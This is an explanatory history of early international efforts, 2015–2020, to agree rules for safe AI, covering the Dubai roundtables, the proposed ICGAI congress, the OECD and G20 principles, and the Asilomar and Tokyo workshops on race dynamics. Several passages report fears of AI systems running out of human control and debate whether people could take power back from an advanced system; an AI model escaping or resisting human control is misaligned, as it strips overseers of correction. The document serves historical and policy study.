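# Early international attempts to agree rules for safe AI, 2015–2020

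## The attempts of 2015–2020 and the terms needed to follow them

Between 2015 and 2020, governments, companies, international organisations and researchers held public and closed meetings to seek shared rules for developing and using artificial intelligence (AI) safely. The meetings produced many lists of principles but no treaty. The first treaty on AI, a convention of the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation of European states, separate from the European Union), opened for signature only in September 2024. Two years later it had not entered into force, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

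The best-documented event that "the 2018 closed-door meetings" could refer to is a roundtable that the United Arab Emirates held in Dubai in February 2018, though no single event has that name.

### What AI could do, and what people feared

The AI systems of the late 2010s were narrow, meaning each did one kind of task. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, 2019) surveyed the policies of the time and covered only narrow systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work at or above human level, was hypothetical.

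The systems were improving fast at their narrow tasks. By the start of 2018 they were near or above human level on standard tests of image and speech recognition. Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2019 Report* (2019) recorded very rapid progress on broad sets of language tasks but weaker scores on tasks that needed reasoning. It also found that the computing power behind leading results had doubled every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months since, which is more than a tenfold increase each year. Publicity tended to present these separate systems as one clever machine. TradeArabia's *World Government Summit to host AI forum* (2018), a preview of the Dubai roundtable, told readers that AI could fly drones, drive cars, detect cancer, trade stocks and win at Candy Crush.

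The worries behind these attempts were mixed. The plainest was accidents, since a car or robot arm controlled by software can hurt people. Discrimination was a worry about systems already in use, such as programs that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Misuse became a public concern in 2018, when it emerged that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had exploited Facebook users' data. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) dates mainstream discussion of civilian AI rules to around 2016 and treats that scandal as the moment when people saw how far the effects of algorithms could reach.

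International discussion of AI weapons began earlier. A UN special rapporteur called for a moratorium on robotic and AI weapons in 2013, and in 2014 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on arms that cause excessive harm, took up the topic. They focused on lethal autonomous weapons, roughly those that select and attack targets without further human action, though states dispute the exact definition.

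The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016) gave loss of control as a reason for Japan's interest in rules. Some experts expected AI to surpass the human brain by 2045, it reported, and many people wanted ways to stop programs from running out of control. The article mentioned programs that leak personal information alongside this concern.

These harms have little in common except the technology. A national regulator can deal with a biased program, but no single state can settle the rules for weapons, and the systems that people feared losing control of did not yet exist. Chesterman notes that the civilian, military and advanced-AI discussions mostly took place in separate expert communities. People at a meeting on "AI governance" could easily have come to discuss different problems.

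Japan moved early among governments. In April 2016 The Japan Times (2016) reported that it would propose eight principles for AI research to the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, at a ministers' meeting in Takamatsu. The Nation described these as rules with which developers "will have to comply". Japan's minister, Sanae Takaichi, proposed something milder at the meeting. In *Towards AI Network Society*, a presentation from her ministry, Tsuchiya (2018) called it a "non-regulatory and non-binding international framework", and the other countries agreed to discuss it on that basis. The Nation may have overstated the plan, or officials may have softened it in the two weeks before the meeting.

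*G7 ICT Ministers’ Meeting*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records that the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich states, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, each sent a director to Takamatsu as an observer. In *Recommendations for the G7 Hiroshima Summit*, Sakamura traces the OECD's principles of May 2019, and those adopted a month later by the G20, a wider group of large economies, to Japan's proposal.

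Groups outside government also took part. Six American technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and the Chinese company Baidu, charities, universities and UN agencies later joined. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, ran its own ethics programme. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, and The Future Society, a think tank then based at Harvard, brought experts together.

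### The forms a shared rule can take

Take one simple rule: test a system before release. It looks quite different depending on the form that parties give it.

- A norm is a shared expectation of how parties should behave, written down or not. Developers test because other developers do, and one who skipped the tests would lose standing among its peers.
- Principles are a written list of general aims. Here the rule shrinks to something like "AI systems should be safe". Japan's draft guidelines of July 2017, which Tsuchiya summarises, come close: developers should "take it into consideration" that their systems will not harm life, body or property. A developer who considered it over lunch has arguably complied.
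- A technical standard sets out the method: which tests, on what data, with what error rate as the pass mark. The IEEE set up working groups to turn its ethics discussions into standards of this sort. Nobody has to follow a standard unless a law, contract or customer demands it.
- A voluntary commitment names the parties. Companies A, B and C will test every new system for certain faults and publish the results. An outsider can now tell whether A did so, but cannot make A do it.
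- A treaty creates legal duties for the states that join it.

The Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) is an example of the treaty form, though it came after the period. Under the draft, states should adopt measures that "require, where appropriate, testing" before a system's first use and again after significant changes. The duty falls on states, which would then have to make developers in their own countries comply. The draft excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. A decent technical standard would give developers more practical guidance. But the draft would require each state to report on its actions within two years of joining and to designate a body to oversee compliance, and no list of principles from the late 2010s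 included similar requirements.

Lawyers call guidelines, codes and standards soft law when no court or treaty body enforces them. A binding agreement is a treaty or contract that creates legal duties for those who join. The difference matters less in practice. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) describes the OECD's recommendation as having no legal force but still committing governments politically to make their best efforts, and Chesterman points out that modern human rights norms grew largely from commitments that had wide membership but imposed weak obligations. Signing a treaty, meanwhile, does not put it into force. The Council of Europe convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the organisation's own members, and by September 2026 only the European Union had deposited one. The other signatories owed only the lesser duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

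The main question in most disputes about 2015–2020 is whether a text was concrete, meaning that it named who must do what, so that an outsider could tell whether it was done. Soft law can be concrete in this sense, and a treaty can be too loosely worded to qualify.

### The kinds of talks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 means talks between officials. The Institute for Regional Security's *Track 1.5 Diplomacy* describes Track 1.5 as talks in which a non-government organisation brings senior officials and influential thinkers together on neutral ground. Track 2 usually means talks between private experts only. The Institute's page also includes ordinary citizens in Track 2, while *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023) puts them in a separate Track 3.

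Researchers at Princeton University, using Joseph Montville's definition, say Track 2 talks are meant to explore solutions without formal negotiation or bargaining for advantage. Participants can float ideas because they cannot commit anyone to them. Many such talks are not meant to produce a text. Fisher and colleagues cite a survey of more than 100 dialogues funded by the United States Institute of Peace, a body set up by Congress. Over half aimed to build relationships, and a little over 30 percent aimed to produce proposals. Those dialogues dealt with conflicts between groups rather than with technology, so the proportions may not carry over, but a meeting that ends without a communiqué has not necessarily failed.

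A multi-stakeholder meeting brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society, so it overlaps with Track 1.5. It can be open or closed, and The Future Society helped to run one of each at about the same time. *UAE Hosts World's First International Forum on Global Governance of AI* (The Future Society, 2018) reports that almost 100 people from over 20 countries attended the closed meeting, a roundtable in Dubai. *A Global Civic Debate on Governing the Rise of Artificial Intelligence* (The Future Society, 2018) reports that the open one, a consultation held in five languages, had 2,200 participants.

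Closed meetings often use the Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute that devised it. Participants may use what they hear but, in the institute's wording, may reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation" of the speakers or of anyone else present. The organisers may apply the rule to all or part of a meeting. It makes events harder to reconstruct later, because a summary may record that "participants supported testing before release" without showing whether a minister or a graduate student said so.

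### A scale for results

Five steps are enough to compare what the meetings produced.

1. Talks only. The parties met, and the organisers may have published a summary, but nobody agreed a text.
2. A joint statement. The parties agreed general aims, such as that AI should be safe.
3. A commitment that names duties. The text says who will test what, and when. Concrete agreement begins here.
4. A commitment that someone checks. An auditor, a secretariat or the other parties look at whether the tests took place.
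5. A legal duty. The commitment is in force as law for those who joined.

The scale ranks texts rather than their effects, so a text can rank high and change little. Some cases also fall between steps. The G7 agreed a code of conduct for advanced AI in October 2023, and since February 2025 companies have been able to report on their own conduct under it (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). This goes beyond step 3, but it is a weak version of step 4 because the companies assess themselves. A treaty that still awaits the ratifications it needs does not count as step 5.

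### The main meetings and texts

Daly and colleagues document most of the non-binding texts up to June 2019, and Tsuchiya covers the G7 meetings. *Outcomes of the G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2016) lists what ministers adopted, and *AI for Good Global Summit Report* (ITU, 2017) describes the Geneva summit. The World Economic Forum (2017) announced a plan with the United Arab Emirates to write global protocols for AI. Havrda's *Takeaways from the World Government Summit 2019* (2019) describes the second Dubai roundtable, and the Council of Europe (2024) traces its convention back to an expert committee, CAHAI. "Members" below means that only an organisation's own members decided, even if observers attended.

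| Date | Meeting or text | Organiser | Parties | Open or closed | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, 2016 | Informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons | CCW | States party to the convention | Closed, members | 1 |
| Apr 2016 | Takamatsu joint declaration | Japan, for the G7 | G7 governments | Closed, members | 2 |
| 2016 | Partnership on AI, with eight tenets | Six US technology companies | Companies, later charities, universities, UN agencies | Closed, members | 2 |
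| Jan 2017 | Asilomar Principles | Future of Life Institute | AI researchers, company staff | Closed, invited | 2 |
| June 2017 | AI for Good Global Summit, Geneva | ITU | UN agencies, companies, researchers | Open | 1 |
| Sept 2017 | Turin ministers' declaration | Italy, for the G7 | G7 governments | Closed, members | 2 |
| Nov 2017 | Global Future Councils, Dubai | World Economic Forum, UAE | Officials, experts | Closed, invited | 1 |
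| Feb 2018 | Global Governance of AI Roundtable, Dubai | UAE, The Future Society | Officials, experts, companies | Closed, invited | 1 |
| 2018 | Guiding principles on autonomous weapons | CCW expert group | States party to the convention | Closed, members | 2 |
| Sept 2018 | Report of the Global Civic Debate | The Future Society | Members of the public, 17 partner bodies | Open | 1 |
| Oct 2018 | Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in AI, Brussels | Conference of data protection commissioners | National data protection authorities | Closed, members | 2 |
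| Feb 2019 | Second Dubai roundtable | UAE | 250 experts | Closed, invited | 1 |
| 2019 | *Ethically Aligned Design* | IEEE | Engineers and other specialists | Open | 2 |
| May 2019 | OECD Principles on AI | OECD | 36 members, six other states | Closed, members | 2 |
| June 2019 | G20 AI Principles | Japan, for the G20 | G20 governments, including the US, China and Russia | Closed, members | 2 |
| 2019–2020 | First meetings of CAHAI | Council of Europe | Member states | Closed, members | 1 |
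| June 2020 | Global Partnership on AI | Canada, France | 15 founding members | Closed, members | 2 |

Nothing in the table gets past step 2. The nearest thing to a legal duty came from the European Union's data protection regulation, which is not in the table. It took effect in 2018, contains rules on automated decisions and applies to some organisations outside the Union. But it is the law of one bloc, and those outside organisations never agreed to it.

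### The positions and the explanations

Some safety researchers wanted the parties to agree on rules before AI became powerful. The OECD's members settled on broad voluntary principles first. Campaigners and some states wanted a treaty covering only autonomous weapons. The governments of the United States and China, whose consent any worldwide rule would need, had their own aims.

There are three competing explanations for why these attempts achieved so little. One is rivalry: states and companies would not accept limits that a competitor might escape. A related fear concerned race dynamics, the pressure on competing developers to cut safety work so as not to fall behind. Chesterman observes that the more capable a state was of deploying autonomous weapons, the less willing it tended to be to accept even non-binding commitments on them, which is consistent with the rivalry explanation. The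 G20 text is harder to reconcile with it, since the United States, China and Russia all agreed to that text, unless rivals will sign anything that does not constrain them.

Another explanation is that the attempts came too early. The technology scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. Rules are easy to impose early on, but nobody yet knows which ones are right, and by the time the harms are clear, change has become difficult. According to Chesterman, serious work on advanced models began only around 2022. If timing was the obstacle, agreements should have become firmer as the systems improved and the risks became clearer.

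The remaining explanation is the form of the meetings. The experts who attended could not commit their governments, which did not build the systems themselves. The weapons talks also required consensus, meaning that a text passed only if no participating state objected. In 2018 the United States and Russia were among the states that blocked formal negotiations. If this explanation is right, the same parties should have made more progress under a different procedure.

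## Closed meetings with governments present: Dubai and New York, 2018

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) held the first Global Governance of AI Roundtable on Saturday 10 February 2018, the day before that year's World Government Summit opened in Dubai. Omar bin Sultan Al Olama, the UAE's Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, hosted the roundtable and organised it with The Future Society. The Future Society announced that it and the UAE wanted "a roadmap for ultimate adoption by nations around the world". Futurism, a technology news site, described the goal in nearly the same words.

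Most of what is known about the day comes from that press release and two Futurism articles. Futurism had exclusive access to the roundtable, and its chief executive moderated a panel at the same summit, according to Zawya's *Artificial Intelligence can be a driver of job growth* (2018). Futurism was therefore not quite an outside observer, but it was much less enthusiastic about the results than the organisers were.

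### Who was in the room

Futurism listed representatives of the IEEE, the OECD and the UN, and managers from IBM Watson, Microsoft, Facebook, OpenAI, Nest, Drive.ai and Amazon AI. The officials came from Italy, France, Estonia, Canada, Russia, Singapore, Australia and the UAE. The individuals included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who works on keeping AI under human control, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on catastrophic risks.

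Futurism's list includes no American or Chinese officials. Every company on it was American, so companies from the leading AI power attended but, as far as anyone has reported, its government did not. The list is incomplete. Futorism ended it by saying that it "goes on and on", and named only eight governments, while the organisers counted more than 20 countries. American or Chinese officials may therefore have attended without being reported. But the host wanted a roadmap for all nations and had good reason to publicise a delegation from Washington or Beijing, and The Future Society's press release mentions neither.

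The attendance figures conflict too. In its other article, Futurism reported "more than 50" leading experts at what it called a "secretive meeting". The Future Society reported almost 100 people in its press release, and over 100 later in 2018 in a workshop proposal, the Internet Governance Forum's *Maturing efficient processes for global governance of AI* (2018). It also described its own role differently, first as helping to convene the roundtable and later as leading its organisation. If Futurism counted only the experts and the organisers counted everyone, the figures are compatible and about 100 is the best estimate. Checking this would require a full list of participants.

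Futurism later amended its main article to state that the event was closed-door and that quotes from it were non-attributable. These terms were looser than the Chatham House Rule because Futurism could still name attendees, but it attributed most of the arguments it reported only to "one panelist" or "another".

### What they discussed

Al Olama opened by predicting that the day would "change history". He said that the last threat of this size had led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, and that the stakes were higher this time. Others repeatedly stressed the urgency. John Havens, who ran the IEEE's ethics programme, told Futurism during a break that "it has to happen now".

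The two questions that caused the most frustration were whether anybody could ban certain kinds of AI research and whether people could ever take power back from a very advanced system. On the second question, Futurism wrote of "truly sentient" AI, which confuses the issue somewhat, since a system could be hard to control without feeling anything.

Futurism reported that those present agreed that nobody can halt scientific progress, and that when governments ban or over-regulate a line of research, it carries on out of sight. They preferred that governments reward research that promises the most benefit for the least risk, and invest heavily in AI research and development themselves. They thought a government that keeps pace with companies is better placed to see problems coming and prevent them.

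The argument is a reasonable one for learning more about AI but a weak one for making it safe, because rewards influence only developers who want them. A developer set on a risky project would lose only a subsidy it may never have applied for. Heavy public investment could also bring governments into the race among developers.

The agreement on bans may have been narrower than it sounds, because Russell, for one, did not think every ban would fail. In December 2018 he spoke on a panel in New York, recorded in the Carnegie Council's *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He recalled that American biologists had persuaded Presidents Johnson and Nixon to give up the country's biological weapons programme, and he wanted the main professional society for AI to adopt a rule against machines that can decide to kill people. Yet he told the audience that none of them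 could stop AI as a whole, because he estimated the value of human-level AI at fifteen thousand trillion dollars. These views are consistent if a ban can work on a particular use of AI but not on the whole field, a distinction that Futurism's summary of the Dubai debate blurs.

Incentives also had critics in Dubai, who feared that public money would speed up the industry and worsen the lack of government oversight they had come to address. One participant suggested opening AI technology to everyone to put all parties on an equal footing, but others replied that this would give access to people with bad intentions. The compromise was to offer incentives only for specific tasks and open access only to specific things, which raised the question of who would choose them. Futurism considered an AI minister the intuitive answer, a post the meeting's host already held. Some objected, asking why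 a country with a minister of AI should not also have a minister of DNA.

According to The Future Society, participants also discussed AI in transport, healthcare, energy, finance and the legal system, and law had its own committee. Futurism reported that the day ended with "few clear answers" and a generally positive mood. One attendee was encouraged to see the same people at all these conferences, reasoning that a field that small could still find solutions. The organisers would compile a report, and the hope was that it would lead to concrete steps.

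### The promised report and the second session

The organisers did produce a report. Javier Juárez Mojica, a commissioner of Mexico's telecommunications regulator, attended the second roundtable in February 2019 and attached the organisers' briefing pack to the official account of his trip (Juárez Mojica, 2019). In the pack, the organisers presented a "Summary Report" on 2018 and described that year's meeting as an exercise in gathering information and taking an inventory of existing and proposed policies, which is much less than a roadmap for all nations.

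Their digest of the report sets out governance in layers, with central values such as equal rights and dignity at the top, followed by ethical principles, then laws and other public policy, then standards and technical controls. It leaves the difficult parts as questions about how many values the whole world should uphold and who has the legitimacy to make rules based on them. Its practical ideas include regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new technology) and government-sponsored evaluations of AI systems. The evaluations come closest to a safety rule, but the digest doesn't specify which systems governments would evaluate or what would happen to one that did badly. The topics for further study were education, trust, privacy, competence and bias, and did not include a ban on research. Only a few lines on keeping humans involved remain from the debate about control, including one that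 "a level of human agency is essential".

For 2019 the organisers promised solutions that governments could more easily put into practice, and they prepared more thoroughly. They drafted background papers and planned two rounds of calls for each of 14 expert groups. Each participant would choose four topics. About 250 people came, according to both Havrda, who took part, and the host in the World Government Summit's *Governance of A.I. Roundtable*. Another participant, Daniel Faggella of the market research firm Emerj, described dozens of tables spread over three or four sessions of about an hour each (Emerj, 2019).

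Juárez Mojica's day gives an idea of the level of discussion. At his first table, participants compared standards that a regulator sets with standards that industry and academics develop and a regulator later adopts. At the second, participants presented a smart-city project from Singapore and an education application from Finland, and he suggested smart security cameras for cities. The third table was about education. At the fourth, participants discussed who would pay for the landing sites and traffic control that civil drones need, and he proposed charging operators a fee, as governments charge companies for radio spectrum. These discussions were useful to a regulator, but they would not help a developer decide what to test before releasing a powerful system.

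AGI had one of the 14 groups, under the title "Governance of the Development of AGI". Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute chaired the session that Faggella joined. Faggella's judgement was that AGI was still not the primary focus of people who work on AI policy, but that it was "on the map". (It was the entire subject of a strategy meeting that the Foresight Institute held in 2018, which Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues wrote up in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2020).)

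Havrda listed two proposals on AGI as takeaways, without naming anyone who had agreed to them. The first was a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory. The best researchers would build AGI together under the highest possible security, and private projects would have incentives to join. Havrda worked for GoodAI, a Czech company trying to develop AGI, so his employer would have been among the projects asked to join. The second proposal was to start work on agreements about sharing the benefits of AGI, perhaps through a new body in which governments, the public, charities and businesses had seats. His subcommittee, on gradual economic and social change, discussed among other things taxing companies on how much of their users' attention their products take up.

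The OECD's expert group on AI held a more productive meeting in the same hotel that week, on 8 and 9 February. It went through a draft of principles for trustworthy AI and approved it in general terms. Juárez Mojica also attended this meeting, and he helped to run the subgroup that wrote the group's definition of AI. The draft then went to the OECD's governing council, and the organisation adopted its principles in May. Some of the same people took part in both meetings within three days. Unlike the OECD group, which was correcting a draft for a council of governments to decide on, the roundtable had 14 topics and nobody to whom it could send a text for adoption.

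### What became of the roadmap

No government is known to have adopted a roadmap from either session. By 2019 the organisers were describing a framework that the UAE could use "as a pioneer" and that other governments could use later. They also wanted the roundtable to become the world's authoritative forum on AI governance. The host claimed that the roundtable was developing a framework with "international legitimacy", but it did not name any state that had given it that legitimacy.

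The roundtable format lasted longer than the roadmap. The UAE Government's *Towards a Future of Responsible AI* (2025) grew out of a later roundtable at the same summit. In it Al Olama, still the minister, asked what responsible AI means and who defines it, and concluded that continuing to have "meaningful conversations" was essential.

Both Dubai sessions belong on step 1 of the scale, talks only. The organisers of the first session compiled the 2018 report, but there is no record that the participants or their governments agreed to its contents, so the report does not move that session to step 2.

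### The proposal for a congress

The other case began with researchers. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought leading AI scientists to Puerto Rico to discuss safety, and Elon Musk gave the institute ten million dollars for research. Part of the money paid for three workshops at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in New York State. Wendell Wallach, a Yale ethicist, led them with Russell and others, and 20 to 25 people attended each.

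Wallach and the lawyer Gary Marchant had already proposed "governance coordinating committees" for new technologies in 2015. Wallach and Marchant (2018) argued that AI and robotics needed such committees because existing government oversight was far too slow. A committee would watch the field, loosely coordinate the many bodies active in it, and look for gaps. If it found that nobody was checking whether medical AI works for patients with rare conditions, it would first ask whether engineers could fix the problem. It would then consider review boards inside companies, followed by standards, laboratory procedures and insurance terms. It would turn to law only if these remedies were insufficient, because laws are hard to pass and change.

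Participants in the final workshop decided to pursue this idea internationally. In the project's draft final report, *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, Wallach recommended that companies, governments, international bodies and AI laboratories convene an International Congress for the Governance of AI by November 2019. The congress would "initiate the creation of a new international mechanism" to monitor AI development and close gaps in oversight.

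A planning meeting followed in New York on 26 September 2018, during the UN General Assembly. A group around Wallach and Russell convened it together with Global Pulse, the UN's data initiative, and the World Technology Network, which gives awards to innovators. Wallach told the December panel that 70 people had attended and had enthusiastically endorsed holding a congress, if possible by November 2019. He mentioned the IEEE, OpenAI and several parts of the UN, including members of the secretary-general's panel on digital cooperation.

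That account comes from the lead organiser, and no independent report of the meeting has turned up. He named no national governments. Diplomats were in the city for the General Assembly and some may well have attended, but the evidence that governments took part is weaker for New York than for Dubai.

At the same December event, Mark Duncan of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs objected to the plan. The organisers often said that they wanted guardrails rather than stop signs. Duncan answered that the UN would probably prefer stop signs, seatbelts and perhaps a moat on either side of the road. He asked how coordinating committees would make anyone respect existing international law. Wallach conceded that a new body would find it very difficult to enforce much, at least initially. He expected some technical standards to take hold anyway, and he wanted to begin with the broad principles people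 already agreed on.

### From Prague to two online sessions

The congress did not take place in November 2019. The organisers held another planning meeting during the 2019 General Assembly and chose Prague as the venue. The City of Prague's *Prague co-organises ICGAI Congress* gave the dates as 16 to 18 April 2020 and expected up to 450 participants. Six weeks before the opening, the organisers cancelled the congress because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

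In a May 2020 webinar, the Carnegie Council's *Agile Global Governance* (2020), Wallach said that China had committed to him that it would attend, and that he had invited the senior Chinese diplomat Fu Ying to be a vice-chair. He said American officials had told him at an OECD meeting in Paris, days before the postponement, that they were still considering whether to attend. He believed that the undecided would have come at the last minute. He may have been right, but organisers tend to believe this, and his word is the only evidence for China's commitment.

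The event would have had modest powers even if both governments had attended. Wallach said in the same webinar that it would not be a congress "in any true legislative sense" and that very little might come of it. He added that neither the leading nations nor the companies wanted an international mechanism with much enforcement power.

The pandemic prevented the congress from meeting in Prague, but it had already missed a date in 2019. The pandemic was also only part of the reason its plans shrank. Wallach's other reason was the growth of other international efforts. When he began, there was little beyond talks on weapons, cybersecurity and digital standards. By 2020 the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the World Economic Forum were all involved, and governments and some companies were organising without him. The congress shifted its focus to getting these efforts to cooperate and including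 people they had left out, such as small nations and indigenous populations. An anonymous foundation had offered matching funds for their travel.

The organisers moved the Prague event to October 2020, then to May 2021, and finally replaced it with two online sessions in March and April 2021. The Digital Watch listing *The International Congress for the Governance of AI (ICGAI)* (2021), from outside the group, confirms the change of format. The first session, transcribed in the Carnegie Council's *Catalyzing Cooperation* (2021), was a series of short talks, several of them prerecorded. Wallach told the audience how sad he was that people could only give presentations instead of sitting together and struggling with the issues.

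Wallach had a proposal to present for a Global Governance Network for AI. A group of 20 to 25 people from governments, universities, Microsoft and Google had devised it at a Stanford workshop in early 2020. The network was meant to help all the interested groups cooperate, including people whom AI systems would affect but who had little say over their use. Wallach said it looked very similar to an advisory body that the UN secretary-general was already proposing. He left open whether the UN could make its version work or whether the world needed a new institution. Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, the UN official who spoke before him, had called the field "already crowded".

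The initiative ended there. The organisers now describe it in the past tense, and ICGAI's *Events* page lists "no upcoming events". In their closing account, ICGAI wrote that they never had any illusion that the congress would govern AI effectively, and Wallach had been candid about enforcement since 2018. But the 2018 recommendation was for a congress that would start building an international mechanism, and by 2021 the organisers had only a written proposal for one and a promise to support the UN's.

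The New York meeting is therefore also on step 1. Its participants agreed only to hold a larger meeting, for which they set a date. That meeting, a congress in Prague, might have reached step 2 by issuing a joint statement. Reaching step 3 would have required a participant to accept a named duty, and the organisers' published plans do not mention anyone offering to do so.

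## The case for agreeing before the technology is powerful

Wallach wanted a congress because existing oversight was too slow for AI systems that were already in use or close to it. Researchers working on AGI safety expected developers to find cooperation hardest when it mattered most, so they wanted everyone to start cooperating while there was still little to fight over.

Advocates of early agreement argued in 2017 and 2018 that developers and governments should start cooperating on small matters immediately. They thought somebody might build AGI within a few decades, and that if several developers believed they were close, each would be tempted to skip safety work to finish first. Developers could hold back together only if they had mutual trust and procedures for coordinating, both of which would take years to build.

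### The argument and its objections

The case for early agreement made a modest claim about when powerful AI might arrive. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda for an Oxford centre on the subject, cited a survey of AI experts. The median expert gave about a 10 percent chance that machines would be better than all humans at all tasks within ten years, and about a 25 percent chance within twenty.

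Experts are poor at such forecasts, and the safety researchers knew it. Dafoe warned that nobody had shown the respondents to be reliable judges of probability. In August 2017 the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that works on new technologies, brought 22 people together in San Francisco, and their estimates ran from 0 to 80 years. The zeros depended on counting human civilisation as a superintelligence, or some primitive system as AGI. Duettmann and colleagues recorded the group's worry about echo chambers, in which people repeat one person's opinion until several people seem to have reached it independently.

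The researchers replied that ignorance is no reason to assume a late date. Dafoe recalled that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers built their first aeroplane two years later. The 2017 group wanted safety measures that would work whether AGI came early or late, with some extra effort on early arrival because it would leave the least time. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to do nothing, but it is less persuasive to a minister with a small staff, who may reasonably deal with biased software already in use before preparing for a 10 percent chance of AGI.

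The claim that racing developers will cut safety work can be illustrated with two companies that each need six months to test a system properly. If one tests for six months and the other for only one, the second finishes first, and if being first is valuable enough, it takes nearly all the reward. Each company can foresee this, so both cut their testing, even if both would have preferred that both test properly. Dafoe made the same point in general terms, and other Oxford researchers had already modelled it as a game. The developers need not have bad motives, and Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, of the Czech company GoodAI, pointed out that one might hurry out of a wish to help humanity.

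Some people at safety researchers' meetings doubted that racing was bad. At a workshop that GoodAI helped organise in Tokyo in October 2017, one topic was whether competition might focus people's efforts and bring out the best solutions, while too much compromise produces something nobody wanted. There was also little sign yet of a ruthless race. A 2017 survey by Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, found 45 AGI projects, many of which collaborated or shared staff.

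Competition improves products when customers can notice faults and switch to another product. It offers less protection against a fault that nobody gets a chance to learn from, which was the kind these researchers feared. The projects were on friendly terms, but that might not last, which was a reason to start working on an agreement at once.

Some people objected that it might be safer to build AGI sooner. Duettmann and colleagues reported two of their arguments in 2017. The first was that computers keep getting more powerful, so an AGI that arrives late might improve itself too fast for people to intervene. The second was that the number of groups able to build one would grow, so it might be best for one of the few leaders to get there first and prevent a hostile party from taking over. On this view, an agreement to slow down would do harm. The participants were the people keenest on an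 agreement, but they did not settle how it should affect the pace of research, and their recommended dates for AGI ranged from "never" to "as soon as possible".

The Tokyo participants thought effective cooperation required trust. They thought developers would earn it by being open about their aims and then acting consistently, which takes time to demonstrate. In their report on Foresight's 2018 meeting, Duettmann and colleagues suggested that plans put in place five to ten years before a struggle over AGI could improve its outcome.

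Trust between researchers does not bind the organisations they work for. Two researchers at rival laboratories may trust each other completely and still have no say over what either board decides. The report argued that companies depend on their researchers, who can refuse to join a firm that behaves badly or push back from inside it. Researchers had also changed their own habits before. In their report on the 2019 meeting, Duettmann and colleagues recalled that people in machine learning had moved their papers from closed journals to open ones despite significant pressure, though that change did not require any company to give up a lead over a competitor.

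The last step of the argument was to start small, for two reasons. Dafoe thought many security problems of the coming years would be "lite" versions of larger, later ones, so solutions to them might serve as a foundation for solving the later problems. Rosa and colleagues drew a point about bargaining from the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold. Developers who assume they won't be first to build a transformative system have good reason to want rules that protect the losers. Once a party is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to want such rules.

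The 2018 report raises a serious objection to its own advice: people usually follow social norms when little is at stake, but it is unclear what happens when the stakes are high. A habit of cooperating on easy questions may not carry over to hard ones. The report also expresses doubt that anyone could check compliance. Satellites can spot a uranium plant or a rocket site, but dangerous AI research looks much like useful AI research.

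Some advocates of early agreement hoped that researchers would first shun those who broke a norm, and that governments would later enforce it. Dafoe saw a trade-off between norms and treaties. Norms can arise without anyone's explicit consent but tend to be crude, while well-specified treaties can work better but require more agreement at the start.

Whether anyone could check compliance depended on how AGI would be built. The 2017 group thought that hardware was relatively easy to monitor and software was not. A 2018 paper described it as possible, though unlikely, that even a small group could acquire what it needed to build AGI, which would make inspection nearly hopeless. But the paper also noted that university students lacked the "big compute" of the top industrial laboratories. If the computing power behind leading results kept growing as fast as it had been, inspectors could at least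 count the very large machines involved.

### Asilomar and Tokyo

The argument received its widest support at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, where the Future of Life Institute gathered more than 100 researchers and other thinkers in January 2017. They produced 23 principles. Under the one on race avoidance, teams developing AI systems should cooperate actively to avoid cutting corners on safety standards.

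Nearly 1,800 AI and robotics researchers signed the principles, along with about 3,900 other people. The signatories included Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI. Leading people at rival laboratories had thus publicly accepted that racing was dangerous.

The signatories had not accepted much else. The principle refers to safety standards, but none existed for advanced AI. It applies to all "teams" without naming any, and a laboratory could sign it and carry on as before. If a laboratory later shortened its testing to beat a rival, critics could accuse it of ignoring the spirit of Asilomar, but not of breaking a promise to test for a set number of weeks or to run a particular type of test.

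The Tokyo workshop of 13 October 2017 was much smaller. GoodAI and the AI Roadmap Institute held it at the office of Araya, a Japanese AI company. Rosa and colleagues listed 14 participants, none of whom represented a government. They included Danit Gal of Peking University, researchers from two Cambridge centres, and Jaan Tallinn, who later attended the Dubai roundtable.

The participants worked on the assumption that developers in 2017 were competing for staff and for small advances in narrow AI, and that a widely recognised race for a winner-takes-all AGI might begin in about 15 years. They thought a single developer might get years ahead of everyone else, or several might advance at a similar level, as the Soviet Union and the United States did in early space exploration. They preferred a future in which more than one developer could survive and use AI, so that it would be "okay to come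 second", which would give developers less reason to skip tests.

They were not asking for strict laws, and they feared that alarm in the media would lead to excessive regulation. One of their examples was the prohibition of alcohol, which can push drinking into illegal places. They also decided they wanted to manage the race rather than avoid it, and planned to rename the prize challenge they were designing, then called "AI Race Avoidance".

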